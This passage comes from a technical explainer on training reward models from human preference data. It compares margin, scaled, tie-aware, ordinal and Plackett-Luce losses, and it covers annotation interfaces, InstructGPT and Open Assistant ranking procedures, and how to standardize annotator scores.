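|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.313 | 0.269 | 1.00 |
| Margin | 1.313 | 0.731 | 2.58 |
| Scaled | 0.627 | 0.538 | 1.69 |

Under the plain loss, people's choices alone determine the score scale. If A scores 1 point higher than B, about 73% of people would choose A, regardless of how strongly they prefer it.

The margin loss treats m as a number of points on the score scale. When m is 2 and A leads by exactly 2 points, the margin loss is 0.693, the same as the plain loss for two responses with equal scores. Training therefore continues to widen the gap until A is well over 2 points ahead. The values of 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better" are arbitrary, and a developer who numbered the grades 10, 20 and 30 would get much larger gaps from the same judgments. With a margin, the logistic function of the gap also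 no longer gives the share of people who would choose A. Larger gaps affect policy training too, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The scaled loss counts a "much better" label as three "slightly better" labels, as if the pair had appeared three times in the data. It does not specify how many points should separate the two responses. If all annotators had chosen the same grade, the gap would settle at 1, as it does with the plain loss. The loss does assume how much weight each grade deserves relative to the others, so one annotator who finds A much better outweighs two who find B slightly better. That may be reasonable, but nothing in the data supports a ratio of three to one over, say, five to one.

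Under all three losses, every label in favor of A pushes the gap up, whatever its current size. If the network already puts A five points ahead and an annotator calls A only slightly better, training still raises A's lead. To treat a weak preference as evidence that the gap is small, developers need a different kind of loss.

### Ties and near-ties

Discarding ties is the simplest policy, but it can remove much of the data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which compares answers to legal questions by a fixed rule instead of asking annotators, starts with 3,600 comparisons and keeps 1,220 after dropping the ties. The dropped ties are direct evidence that two scores should be close together.

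One way to use it is to make the tie an outcome of the model. The statisticians Rao and Kupper extended Bradley-Terry in this way in 1967, with a parameter λ that sets how readily people declare a tie:

P(A wins) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + λ × exp(r(B)))

B's chance of winning has the same form with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With λ = 1 there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. With λ = 2, the probabilities for A against B are 57.6% for A, 15.5% for B and 26.9% for a tie. For A against C, where the true gap is 2, the probability of a tie falls to 15.0%. The loss for a tied pair is the negative logarithm of the tie probability. It is lowest when the scores are equal, so training on a tie moves the two scores closer together.

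The other way is to keep the Bradley-Terry model and soften the label. An ordinary label is 1 if the annotator prefers A and 0 if the annotator prefers B. A soft label p can be any number in between, with 0.5 for a tie:

loss = −p × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) × log σ(r(B) − r(A))

For a tie and a gap of 1, the loss is 0.813. It falls to its minimum of 0.693 when the gap is zero.

Soft labels can also express grades. In one published scheme, four grades of preference become 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10 for a label of 0.75 and at 2.94 for a label of 0.95, so training on a weak preference now shrinks a gap that is too large. The scheme's weakness is that somebody has to pick the numbers. Liu and colleagues propose defining them in the instructions by telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer this response. The method then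 requires only that annotators' labels are right on average, but even that is demanding, because annotators would have to judge public opinion as well as the two responses.

### What the experiments with ties found

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested soft labels on two small models, with one and two billion parameters. They simulated the labels instead of collecting them from people. A larger reward model estimated the share of people who would prefer each response, and they drew labels from those estimates, treating them as true. Finer labels barely changed accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but raised it considerably on RewardBench, whose pairs come from elsewhere.

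| Labels | Llama model, RewardBench | Gemma model, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels (no ties) | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (with ties) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The true share itself | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie option, but it would probably be smaller with real annotators. If 73.1% of people prefer A to B, simulated annotators with two options choose B 26.9% of the time. With three options, they declare a tie 53.8% of the time and choose A otherwise, which gives the correct average without anyone choosing B. Real annotators with a tie option will still sometimes pick the worse response.

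In another experiment, Liu and colleagues held the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share that were ties. Including some ties improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, with the Gemma model rising from 93.6% with no ties to 95.3% with half the pairs tied. Results on RewardBench showed no clear pattern, at 83.2% with no ties, 84.9% with a quarter tied and 82.8% with half tied. When every pair was a tie, both models did no better than guessing, which is unsurprising because a network can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

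Ties also kept the models from becoming overconfident. The Gemma model's loss against the true shares was 0.60 with a quarter of the pairs tied and 6.48 without ties. A model that called every pair even would get 0.693, so without ties the gaps between scores had become much too large.

The experiment fixed the total number of pairs, so each tie took the place of a pair that had a winner. In practice, developers have already paid for the ties, and discarding them leaves fewer pairs to train on. The case for including ties is therefore somewhat stronger than it appears from the accuracy figures.

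### Learning the grades from the data

Liu and colleagues reject models with a tie outcome because λ has to be tuned by hand, and every further grade would need another parameter. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learn these parameters during training, along with the scores. The parameters are cut points that divide the range of possible score gaps into intervals, one for each grade. The model assumes that an annotator perceives the true gap plus random noise and reports the grade of the interval where the result falls.

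Suppose the cut points are at 0.2, 1 and 2, with matching ones on the negative side. For A and B, whose true gap is 1, annotators would respond as follows:

| Grade | Share of annotators |
|---|---|
| A much better | 27% |
| A better | 23% |
| A slightly better | 19% |
| Tie | 8% |
| B slightly better | 11% |
| B better | 7% |
| B much better | 5% |

The loss is the negative log probability of the grade the annotator chose. A "slightly better" label pulls the gap toward the middle of its interval, here 0.6, whether the gap is too small or too large. If the only grades are a tie and a win for either item, the model is the same as Rao and Kupper's, and the cut point is log λ.

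Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models of seven or eight billion parameters on two NVIDIA datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, giving twelve comparisons. Learned cut points, with the same values in both directions, beat the margin loss, the scaled loss and soft labels in seven of the twelve. The ranking of the other three methods depended on the base model. When the models were trained on HelpSteer2 and tested on RewardBench, the margin loss did best of the three with Llama, the scaled loss with Mistral and soft labels with Zephyr. Wang and colleagues had found that the scaled loss beat the margin loss on their own Llama model, so neither result is enough to show which of these two losses a developer should use.

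Predicting the grade is harder than predicting the winner. On 448 held-out pairs, the model with learned cut points predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. For a reward model trained with the margin loss, with cut points fitted afterwards, the figures were 16% and 49%.

The researchers also report that when their model ranked a pair wrongly, the average size of the error was 87% smaller than with the plain loss. Some of this reduction may reflect a smaller scale rather than better rankings, because errors are measured in points of score and the training method penalizes large cut points, which tends to shrink the whole scale. The number of errors on RewardBench, which fell from 433 to 282, does not depend on the scale.

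Learned cut points can adjust to annotators who use the scale in an unexpected way. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted the training labels by one grade, the benchmark results hardly changed, because the cut points moved with the labels. This should help with a vendor whose annotators all exaggerate. A dataset like HelpSteer3-Preference, where one vendor's annotators gave stronger judgments than the other's, would need a separate set of cut points for each vendor.

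### Inferring strength from response times

Asking people to grade the strength of their preference takes extra work, and they may not know how strong it is. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, try to infer strength from information that developers may already have. They were motivated mainly by response time, since psychologists and economists have found that people tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference.

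Raw times are hard to use because some people read faster than others and some responses are longer. ResponseRank therefore compares times only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator, and uses only their order. Suppose one annotator takes 4 seconds to choose A over C and 9 seconds to choose A over B. ResponseRank places the A and C comparison first, the A and B comparison second, and a dummy entry with a fixed score of zero last. Each comparison's score is the gap in reward between its preferred and rejected responses.

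The training loss comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item. With the true gaps of 2 between A and C and 1 between A and B, the comparison of A and C ranks first with probability 0.665, and the comparison of A and B then ranks above the dummy with probability 0.731. The whole ranking therefore has a probability of 0.486 and a loss of 0.721. If the network swapped the gaps, putting A one point above C and two above B, the loss would be 1.535. The plain loss would total 0.440 in both cases.

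With the dummy entry, the network also learns the direction of each preference, because a comparison ranks above zero only if the preferred response has the higher score. If a group contains a single comparison, the loss is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss. Developers can therefore mix comparisons with and without usable response times.

In simulations, where fast choices reflected strong preferences, ResponseRank needed only 61 to 83% of the data to match the plain loss. Response times did not help on MultiPref, a real dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared language model responses, with four annotations per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this is because the workers also had to enter preference strengths, judge separate qualities and write reasons, so the response times measured how long they took to fill in a form. A fairer test would record the choice first and show the other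 questions afterwards. Even then, someone who clicks quickly at random would seem to have very strong preferences.

The researchers tried two other signals on MultiPref. Ranking comparisons by how much the four annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points over the plain loss. It also matched the plain loss with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the preference strength that annotators stated, "slight" or "clear", raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement is evidently the better signal here, but it requires several annotators per pair. With four annotators, a developer could also turn a three-to-one vote into a soft label of 0.75.

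### Good pairs and bad pairs

A comparison cannot show whether both responses are good or both are bad. Lambert notes that the preferred response is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Suppose response A is right, B is wrong, and C is worse than B. Annotators might prefer B to C as often as they prefer A to B. Recording preference strength doesn't solve this problem, because it measures only how much better one response is than the other, and a slight preference is possible between two excellent answers or two useless ones.

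The scores have no natural zero for the same reason. The strongest reward model from HelpSteer2-Preference scored the responses in RewardBench between −33.5 and 2.7, and nothing in that range marks the point where responses become acceptable. This is a problem in best-of-N sampling, where a developer generates several responses and shows the user the one with the highest score, even if all of them are bad.

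Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, address this by adding a button that rejects both responses. They fix the score of rejection at zero, so that for two responses

P(A chosen) = exp(r(A)) / (1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

and the 1 in the denominator stands for the reject button. Suppose that annotators' standard for an acceptable answer about the Eiffel Tower lies halfway between A and B. The scores of A, B and C are then 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Faced with B and C, 55% of annotators reject both, 33% choose B and 12% choose C. With A and B, the share who reject both falls to 31%. Among those who do choose, A still beats B 73.1% of the time, so the reject button adds a zero point without changing the gaps.

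The standard for a good enough response can differ from prompt to prompt. People may reject a factual answer for one error but forgive several in a story. A positive score therefore means that a response is good enough for its prompt, and scores for different prompts still can't be compared.

Rho and Lee tested the idea on film reviews completed by a very small language model, with simulated annotators who preferred positive reviews. Across 1,000 prompts, the reward model accepted 104 bad completions with one sample per prompt and 210 with the best of 32, because picking the highest score favors completions that the reward model scores too high. When they raised the passing score and allowed the system to stop after 16 samples, the number fell to 63, with little loss in average quality. There is no comparable test with human annotators.

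NVIDIA's "neither response is valid" labels could serve the same purpose if developers kept them. The zero point would then depend on the instructions. NVIDIA's annotators were supposed to reject only egregious failures, so a score just above zero would mean only that the response was tolerable.

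## Rankings of three or more responses

An annotator who reads two responses and compares them gives one preference, while an annotator who reads four and ranks them gives six, one for each pair. OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT to gather comparisons faster. However, the usual training loss treats the six preferences as separate judgments, even though the annotator made only one.

### Collecting a ranking

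The most direct interface shows the responses as cards that the annotator drags into order. Open Assistant's volunteers used one like this, described in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023). They could also indicate that all the replies were factually incorrect, which a ranking alone can't show. The guidelines told volunteers to read every reply, put accuracy and helpfulness first, and ignore length. A reply that admits not knowing the answer goes below correct replies but above incorrect ones. By that rule, "I don't know" would rank above answer B, even though B has the right year.

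Developers can also have annotators score the responses before sorting them. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), InstructGPT's annotators gave each response a score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content. They then ranked the whole set, and OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. Scoring first takes longer than just dragging cards, but it makes annotators consider each response on its own, and the scores already determine most of the ranking.

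A third option is to ask only for the best and the worst response, which survey researchers call best-worst scaling. With three responses, this produces a full ranking. With four, it orders five of the six pairs, all except the two middle responses. In general, it orders 2K − 3 pairs, where K is the number of responses, so with nine responses it orders 15 of the 36 pairs.

Asking only for the best and worst answers makes sense because annotators are least reliable in the middle of a ranking. Suppose a fourth answer, D, gets both facts about the Eiffel Tower wrong and adds an invented anecdote, for a true score of −1. An annotator who follows the Plackett-Luce model would put all four answers in the right order 31% of the time and would name A as the best and D as the worst 45% of the time.

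### How many responses to rank

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that ranking five responses is faster than judging all ten pairs separately. Much of the time saved is reading time, because judging ten separate pairs means reading 20 responses instead of five. Annotators who rank also don't need to compare every pair, because if they prefer A to B and B to C, they can place A above C without comparing the two directly.

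| Responses | Pairs | Responses to read if pairs are separate | Comparisons an efficient sort needs at most | Chance of a fully correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 49% |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 31% |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 7 | 20% |
| 7 | 21 | 42 | 13 | 8% |
| 9 | 36 | 72 | 19 | 3% |

The last column assumes that the annotator follows the Plackett-Luce model and that neighboring responses are one point apart. Real responses are often closer than that, so even a careful annotator will almost never put nine of them in the right order. Most of the mistakes will be between neighbors, so a long ranking is still useful overall even though the order of adjacent responses is unreliable.

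It is less clear how many responses annotators can rank before they start guessing. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, cite advice to rank no more than seven options, based on the limits of human memory and processing. OpenAI had annotators rank up to nine responses, but the limit for chatbot responses may well be lower than seven, since several paragraphs of text are harder to keep in mind than a digit or a word.

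InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is about how often the Bradley-Terry model predicts two annotators will agree when the responses' scores differ by 1.6 points. They evidently did not guess on most comparisons. But this rate is an average, and they could still have guessed often in the middle of the longer rankings.

### Two ways to train on a ranking

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives two losses for rankings. The simpler one splits the ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each. For A over B over C, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0, the pairs are A over B, A over C and B over C. Multiplying their probabilities gives

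0.731 × 0.881 × 0.731 = 0.471

The other loss uses the Plackett-Luce model's series of choices. At each step, the annotator picks the best remaining response, and the probability of a choice is

exp(score of the chosen response) / sum of exp(score) over all remaining responses

For the three answers, the annotator picks A first with probability 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718 + 1) = 0.665. The choice between B and C is an ordinary comparison, which B wins with probability 0.731. The ranking therefore has a probability of

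0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486

The loss is 0.721 for Plackett-Luce and 0.753 for the three pairs added together.

The two probabilities differ because splitting the ranking into pairs treats the three preferences as independent, as if a different annotator had judged each pair. Three annotators could between them prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible when one annotator ranks all three responses. The table compares the two models.

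| Outcome | Plackett-Luce | Three independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48.6% | 47.1% |
| A, C, B | 17.9% | 17.3% |
| B, A, C | 21.6% | 17.3% |
| B, C, A | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| C, A, B | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| C, B, A | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Preferences that go in a circle | 0% | 12.7% |

Splitting a ranking into pairs still gives the correct probability for each pair. In the Plackett-Luce column, the three rankings that place A above B add up to 73.1%, which equals the Bradley-Terry probability. When developers train on many rankings, the updates to each score gap therefore average to zero at the true scores under both losses. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a general proof that the two methods estimate the same parameters.

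Splitting a ranking of three responses into three pairs overstates the amount of evidence. If an annotator underrates response A, the two pairs that include A are likely to be wrong together. Even with the Plackett-Luce loss, 100 rankings determine the gaps between the responses' scores only about as precisely as 80 to 89 sets of three separate comparisons. Ranking is still more efficient, since it requires reading three responses instead of six.

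Under the Plackett-Luce model, rankings don't determine an absolute reward scale, because adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, just as with Bradley-Terry. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is therefore wrong about this model when it says that training on rankings teaches an absolute scale while training on pairs teaches only differences. A single ranking also records only the order of the responses, although the guide says it captures how much better the first is than the third. The sizes of the gaps have to be inferred from how often rankings disagree, as they are with comparisons.

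### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model

OpenAI had each annotator rank four to nine responses to a prompt, then split the rankings into pairs. The 33,000 training prompts could have produced from 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI dropped the ties.

At first, the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the network updated on it up to eight times in a single pass through the data. The reward model overfitted, meaning it did well on the training responses but worse on new ones.

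The researchers solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch, so the network made a single update from all of them. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, this greatly improved accuracy on held-out data, although more than one pass through the data still caused overfitting. Each batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

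The change also saved computation, because the network scores each of nine responses once and reuses the scores in all 36 pairs. Scoring both responses in every pair separately would take 72 passes. OpenAI divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. Otherwise, a prompt with nine responses would have counted six times as much as one with four.

Batching the pairs together meant that the network no longer had repeated chances to memorize the same response. The pairs were still not independent, though the loss treated each one as a separate judgment.

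### How Open Assistant merged its rankings

Open Assistant collected several volunteers' rankings of each set of replies. Before training, Kilcher and colleagues merged these rankings using a variant of a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. For each pair of replies, the method counts how many volunteers prefer each one. It then accepts the majority preferences one by one, starting with the strongest, and skips any that contradict the order implied by those already accepted.

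In their example, two volunteers rank A, B, C and one ranks B, A, C. All three place A and B above C, so the method accepts those preferences first. It then accepts A over B, by two votes to one, and the merged ranking is A, B, C.

Merging makes the data consistent but discards the size of the majority. If the developers had kept the votes separate, two votes for A and one for B would have pushed the gap between A's and B's rewards toward 0.69 points. The merged ranking only places A above B, so every update widens the gap, just as it does for A and C, where the preference for A was unanimous.

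The project's published settings specify three rankings per set. With three rankings, a cycle among three replies always consists of three two-to-one majorities. These are equally strong, so the method has to break the tie in some other way. The same settings allow at most two replies to a message, so a "ranking" under them is just a comparison, though the settings changed during the project.

Kilcher and colleagues then split the merged rankings into pairs and trained a reward model on them, as OpenAI had. Reinforcement learning with that model improved some benchmark results but not others, whereas OpenAI had reported more uniform gains. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this is partly because their volunteers ranked replies written by other people instead of on-policy responses.

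### What the theory proves

Zhu and colleagues worked out how well the two losses recover the true reward. Their analysis makes three main assumptions:

- The reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response.
- Annotators' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly.
- The number of responses per ranking is small.

The theory therefore covers a reward model in which developers train only the final layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

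Under these assumptions, the weights estimated with either loss approach the true weights as the data grows. With d features and n rankings, the error shrinks in proportion to the square root of d/n, so halving it takes four times as many rankings. This error includes only differences between responses of the kind the data covers.

The Plackett-Luce loss is also more efficient, meaning that when n is large, its estimates vary less from one dataset to another than those from splitting. This is because no well-behaved estimation method has a lower variance in large samples than maximizing the true probability of the data, whereas splitting maximizes the product of the pair probabilities.

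The theorem doesn't give the typical size of the advantage, but it is easy to calculate for the Eiffel Tower answers. Splitting would need about 5% more rankings than the Plackett-Luce loss to estimate the gap between A and C with the same precision, 9% more for B and C, and less than 1% more for A and B. So for rankings of three, the choice of loss matters much less than the quality of the annotators.

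The advantage can grow with longer rankings. Zhu and colleagues simulated rankings of four and nine responses, with three random features per response and between 10 and 500 rankings. As the data grew, the Plackett-Luce loss had the smaller error in both cases, and the gap was larger with nine responses. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but it provides no evidence about people because the simulated annotators followed the model perfectly.

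For small datasets, the theory doesn't show which loss is better. The proven upper bound on the error is worse for Plackett-Luce because it grows with the square of K, while the bound for splitting does not. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof.

The first assumption doesn't usually hold for large networks, because developers train all the layers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and this changes the features. Zhu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the true reward still minimizes the loss on pairs split from rankings, even if that reward isn't linear. This result doesn't establish whether training will find the true reward or how much data it would need. Their error bound for nonlinear rewards on pairs contains a term that doesn't shrink as developers collect more comparisons.

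An accurate reward model also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 points on average, however large the dataset. A response that rarely appears in the data can get too high a score by chance, and the policy will then choose it. Rankings have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues propose lowering the scores of responses that the data covers poorly. The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF has a similar effect because it keeps the policy near its starting point.

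### Comparisons of the two losses

More recent work gives both sides some support. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from rankings made by vision-language models, reviews two studies of the question. Xu and Kankanhalli found that when preferences are nearly unanimous, a tiny change in one preference can greatly alter either model's prediction for another.

If responses A and C each beat response B 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A and C are equally good. If C instead beats B 99.9% of the time, a change of less than one percentage point, the model predicts that C beats A 91% of the time. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the Plackett-Luce model is less sensitive to such changes. This sensitivity matters most for factual prompts, where nearly everyone prefers the correct answer.

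Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can make the Plackett-Luce model use data more efficiently, which earlier analyses had failed to show. But when they trained on the same rankings with Plackett-Luce and with a method based on splitting, the splitting method took less computation and performed better. This comparison is more relevant to a developer choosing a loss, though it comes from one study and Plackett-Luce could do better on other data.

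Such a result may occur because annotators don't rank the way the Plackett-Luce model assumes. Many people find it easier to throw out the worst response first and work upward. If an annotator did this with the three answers, again with probabilities that depend on the scores, the ranking A, C, B would come up 21.6% of the time instead of 17.9%. The Plackett-Luce loss would then settle on a gap of about 0.9 between B and C, where the true gap is 1. Splitting rankings into pairs would still find the correct gap, because each pair on its own follows the Bradley-Terry model whether the annotator works from the top or the bottom.

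Incomplete rankings are also easier to use when split into pairs. If an annotator puts A first and ties B with C, developers can train on A over B and A over C and drop the remaining pair. The basic Plackett-Luce formula has no term for a tie. Developers could still use it here by training only on the choice of A from all three, but if the tie were for first place, they would have to extend the model or add up the probabilities of every ranking consistent with the annotator's answer.

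## Scores and ratings

Scores, unlike comparisons, can show that a response is bad and not just worse than another. In principle, they also let developers compare responses to different prompts, as long as annotators mean the same thing by the same number.

### Scales, sliders and thumbs

A common choice is a five-point scale with a written description, or anchor, for each point. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In shortened form, the anchors for correctness are:

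| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 4 | Completely correct, with no necessary detail missing |
| 3 | Mostly accurate, with a little missing but nothing misleading |
| 2 | A mix of correct and incorrect information |
| 1 | Some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete |
| 0 | Completely incorrect |

By these anchors, answer A about the Eiffel Tower gets a 4, B a 2 and C a 0. An answer that gave the right year but no height would be harder to score, since it contains nothing false but leaves out half of what the user asked for.

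Complexity and verbosity describe a response without grading it. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt is a yes-or-no question. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3 and 2. Annotators also ticked boxes for particular faults, such as missing information or contradictions, and recorded how confident they were about correctness.

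Other projects use sliders. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with various chatbots, participants rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the dataset, explains that the slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that participants wouldn't fix on particular values.

People can't judge quality to within one point on a 100-point scale. PRISM participants sometimes received identical responses from two chatbots and did not always give them the same score. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) therefore suggests treating gaps of less than 5 to 10 points as ties. Some of the noise may come from handling the slider. Knowles and Lo (2024) point out in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* that a slight mouse movement on a sensitive slider can noticeably change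 the score.

The simplest scale has two points, thumbs up and thumbs down, and product users supply the ratings.

### Why the numbers are hard to pool

Annotators use the same scale differently. Knowles and Lo examined data in which several annotators had scored the same translations from 0 to 100, and found that the annotators varied greatly in which parts of the scale they used. Because the translations were the same, differences in their quality can't explain this.

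Annotators often disagree on scores even when they have detailed instructions. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 annotators scored Korean responses from 1 to 5. They had half an hour of training, a rubric and a reference answer worth a 5. Two annotators gave the same response the same score only 52.2% of the time, and their scores differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time. They agreed most often on the lowest score and least often on the highest, so bad responses were evidently easier to recognize than excellent ones.

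Averaging several people's scores removes much of this noise. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people scored how well captions matched images. Their individual scores were inconsistent, but their average correlated at 0.93 with the reference scores, which were averages from a larger dataset. Collecting eight scores per response to train a reward model would be expensive, and HelpSteer2 has about three.

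Ratings of good responses also cluster near the top of the scale. In HelpSteer2, the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, up from 3.30 in the original HelpSteer, because the newer models rarely wrote anything incoherent. When nearly every response gets full marks, better responses are hard to tell apart by score. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) cites this saturation as one reason to collect comparisons alongside ratings.

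Agreement coefficients also fall when scores crowd together. After cleaning, HelpSteer2 had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 for helpfulness but 0.43 for coherence, with disagreements weighted by their squared size. Kappa divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected from chance, which is about four times smaller for coherence because its scores are close together. A one-point disagreement therefore lowers kappa about four times as much for coherence as for helpfulness, so the lower kappa doesn't necessarily mean that annotators differed more about coherence.

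Finally, annotators' standards drift. Knowles and Lo note that scoring may change as annotators get used to a task or grow tired. Annotators also adjust to the general quality of what they see. If developers collect data in batches while their policy improves, a 4 in the last batch may go to a better response than a 4 in the first, and the average score could stay flat even though the responses had improved.

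NVIDIA tried to make scores more consistent by having each annotator rate both responses to a prompt in sequence and give a much better response a much higher score. Agreement on helpfulness was still low at first, with a kappa of only 0.47. It rose to 0.71 after the researchers clarified the guidelines, the vendor removed unreliable annotators and the team kept only the three most similar scores for each response. Part of that rise is automatic, because discarding the scores that disagree most increases agreement.

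### Standardizing each annotator

The usual correction for lenient and harsh annotators is to replace each score with

z = (score − annotator's average score) / annotator's standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely the annotator's scores spread around their average. Suppose one annotator gives A, B and C scores of 5, 4 and 3, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1. Their averages are 4 and 2, and both have a standard deviation of 0.816. After standardization, both sets of scores become 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

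Without this correction, if C's score came from the first annotator and A's from the second, both would be 3, and the worst and best answers would look equally good.

Standardization assumes that the annotators judged responses of similar quality. Now suppose that both apply exactly the same standard, but the second annotator happened to receive three worse answers, which really deserve 3, 2 and 1. The numbers are the same as before, so the standardized scores are too:

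| | Deserved score | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator's best answer | 5 | 1.22 |
| First annotator's middle answer | 4 | 0 |
| First annotator's worst answer | 3 | −1.22 |
| Second annotator's best answer | 3 | 1.22 |
| Second annotator's middle answer | 2 | 0 |
| Second annotator's worst answer | 1 | −1.22 |

After standardization, two answers that both deserve a 3 end up 2.45 points apart, and an answer that deserves a 2 outranks one that deserves a 3, even though the original scores had no errors.

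*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) shows that standardizing human scores can make a system's rank depend on which other systems its annotators scored. WMT, an annual machine translation conference, ranks competing systems by standardized scores. Its organizers originally aimed to give every annotator the same mix of systems, but in 2019 they began drawing whole documents at random for some tasks, so the mix could vary. In Knowles's example, a raw score of 50 becomes 0 in a batch with scores of 25, 50, 50 and 75. It becomes 0.39 if the batch is 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 if it is 25, 50, 75 and 100. In simulations based on WMT data, the presence of one very good or very bad system could change the ranking of the others.

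Reward modeling has the same problem whenever developers assign work by expertise. If specialists get the difficult prompts, on which models do worse, standardizing each rater's scores inflates the ratings of those responses.

One remedy is a calibration set, a small group of responses that every annotator scores. If one annotator gives responses A, B and C scores of 5, 4 and 3, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1, the two-point difference must come from the annotators. Developers can then add two points to the second annotator's other scores. Assigning responses to annotators at random also works on average, if each annotator scores many responses.

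### Four ways to train on scores

Developers can train on scores directly, treat them as ordered categories, use only the ranking they imply, or convert them into pairs.

| Training method | What it keeps | What it discards or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The level of each score and the size of the gaps | Assumes that every step on the scale is equally large |
| Ordinal model | The level of each score | Discards the numerical spacing and learns its own |
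| Ranking error | The order of the rating classes | Discards the size of the gaps |
| Conversion into pairs | Which response to a prompt scored higher | Discards the level and, usually, ties and the size of the gaps |

**Squared error.** A regression reward model learns to predict the score itself, with

loss = (predicted score − annotator's score)²

If the network predicts 3.5 for B and the annotator gave it a 3, the loss is 0.25. Training lowers the prediction to 3 and no further, whereas under Bradley-Terry a unanimous preference would keep widening the gap between the scores of A and B. If one annotator gives A a 5 and another gives it a 3, the loss is lowest at their average of 4.

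The main advantage of scores is that they mean the same thing for every prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that a response with a predicted score of 4 is better than a response to another prompt with a predicted score of 2, which doesn't follow from Bradley-Terry scores. This holds only to the extent that annotators scored consistently across prompts. Training with squared error also can't teach a model to prefer one of two responses that both received full marks, because their targets are the same.

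For HelpSteer2, the researchers gave the network five output heads, one for each attribute. Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so they combined three of the predictions:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

If responses A, B and C get 4, 2 and 0 for both helpfulness and correctness, and all get 4 for coherence, their rewards are 7.6, 4.7 and 1.8. The researchers chose the weights that best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench. When they tested the same 70-billion-parameter model on that benchmark, they used all five attributes and gave verbosity a weight of −0.4. Tuning the weights on the benchmark probably made the results look slightly better than they would be on new data.

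Longer responses are often more helpful, so a model trained on plain preferences may learn to reward length itself. Wang and colleagues argue that a separate verbosity score helps the model distinguish length from quality. But the attributes overlap heavily, and correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. In the group's later experiments for HelpSteer2-Preference, a model with only a helpfulness head scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and one with all five heads scored 92.4%. The extra heads are therefore more useful for seeing why a response scored badly than for ranking responses.

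The quality of the scores mattered far more. Training the same Llama model on the same five attributes gave 88.8% on RewardBench with HelpSteer2 and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 had at least three annotators per response instead of one, and its responses came from stronger models.

**Ordinal models.** Squared error treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which annotators may not. An ordinal model learns cut points along the reward scale, as Afsharrad and colleagues do for graded comparisons, but here they apply to the reward of a single response:

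P(score is k or lower) = σ(cut point k − r)

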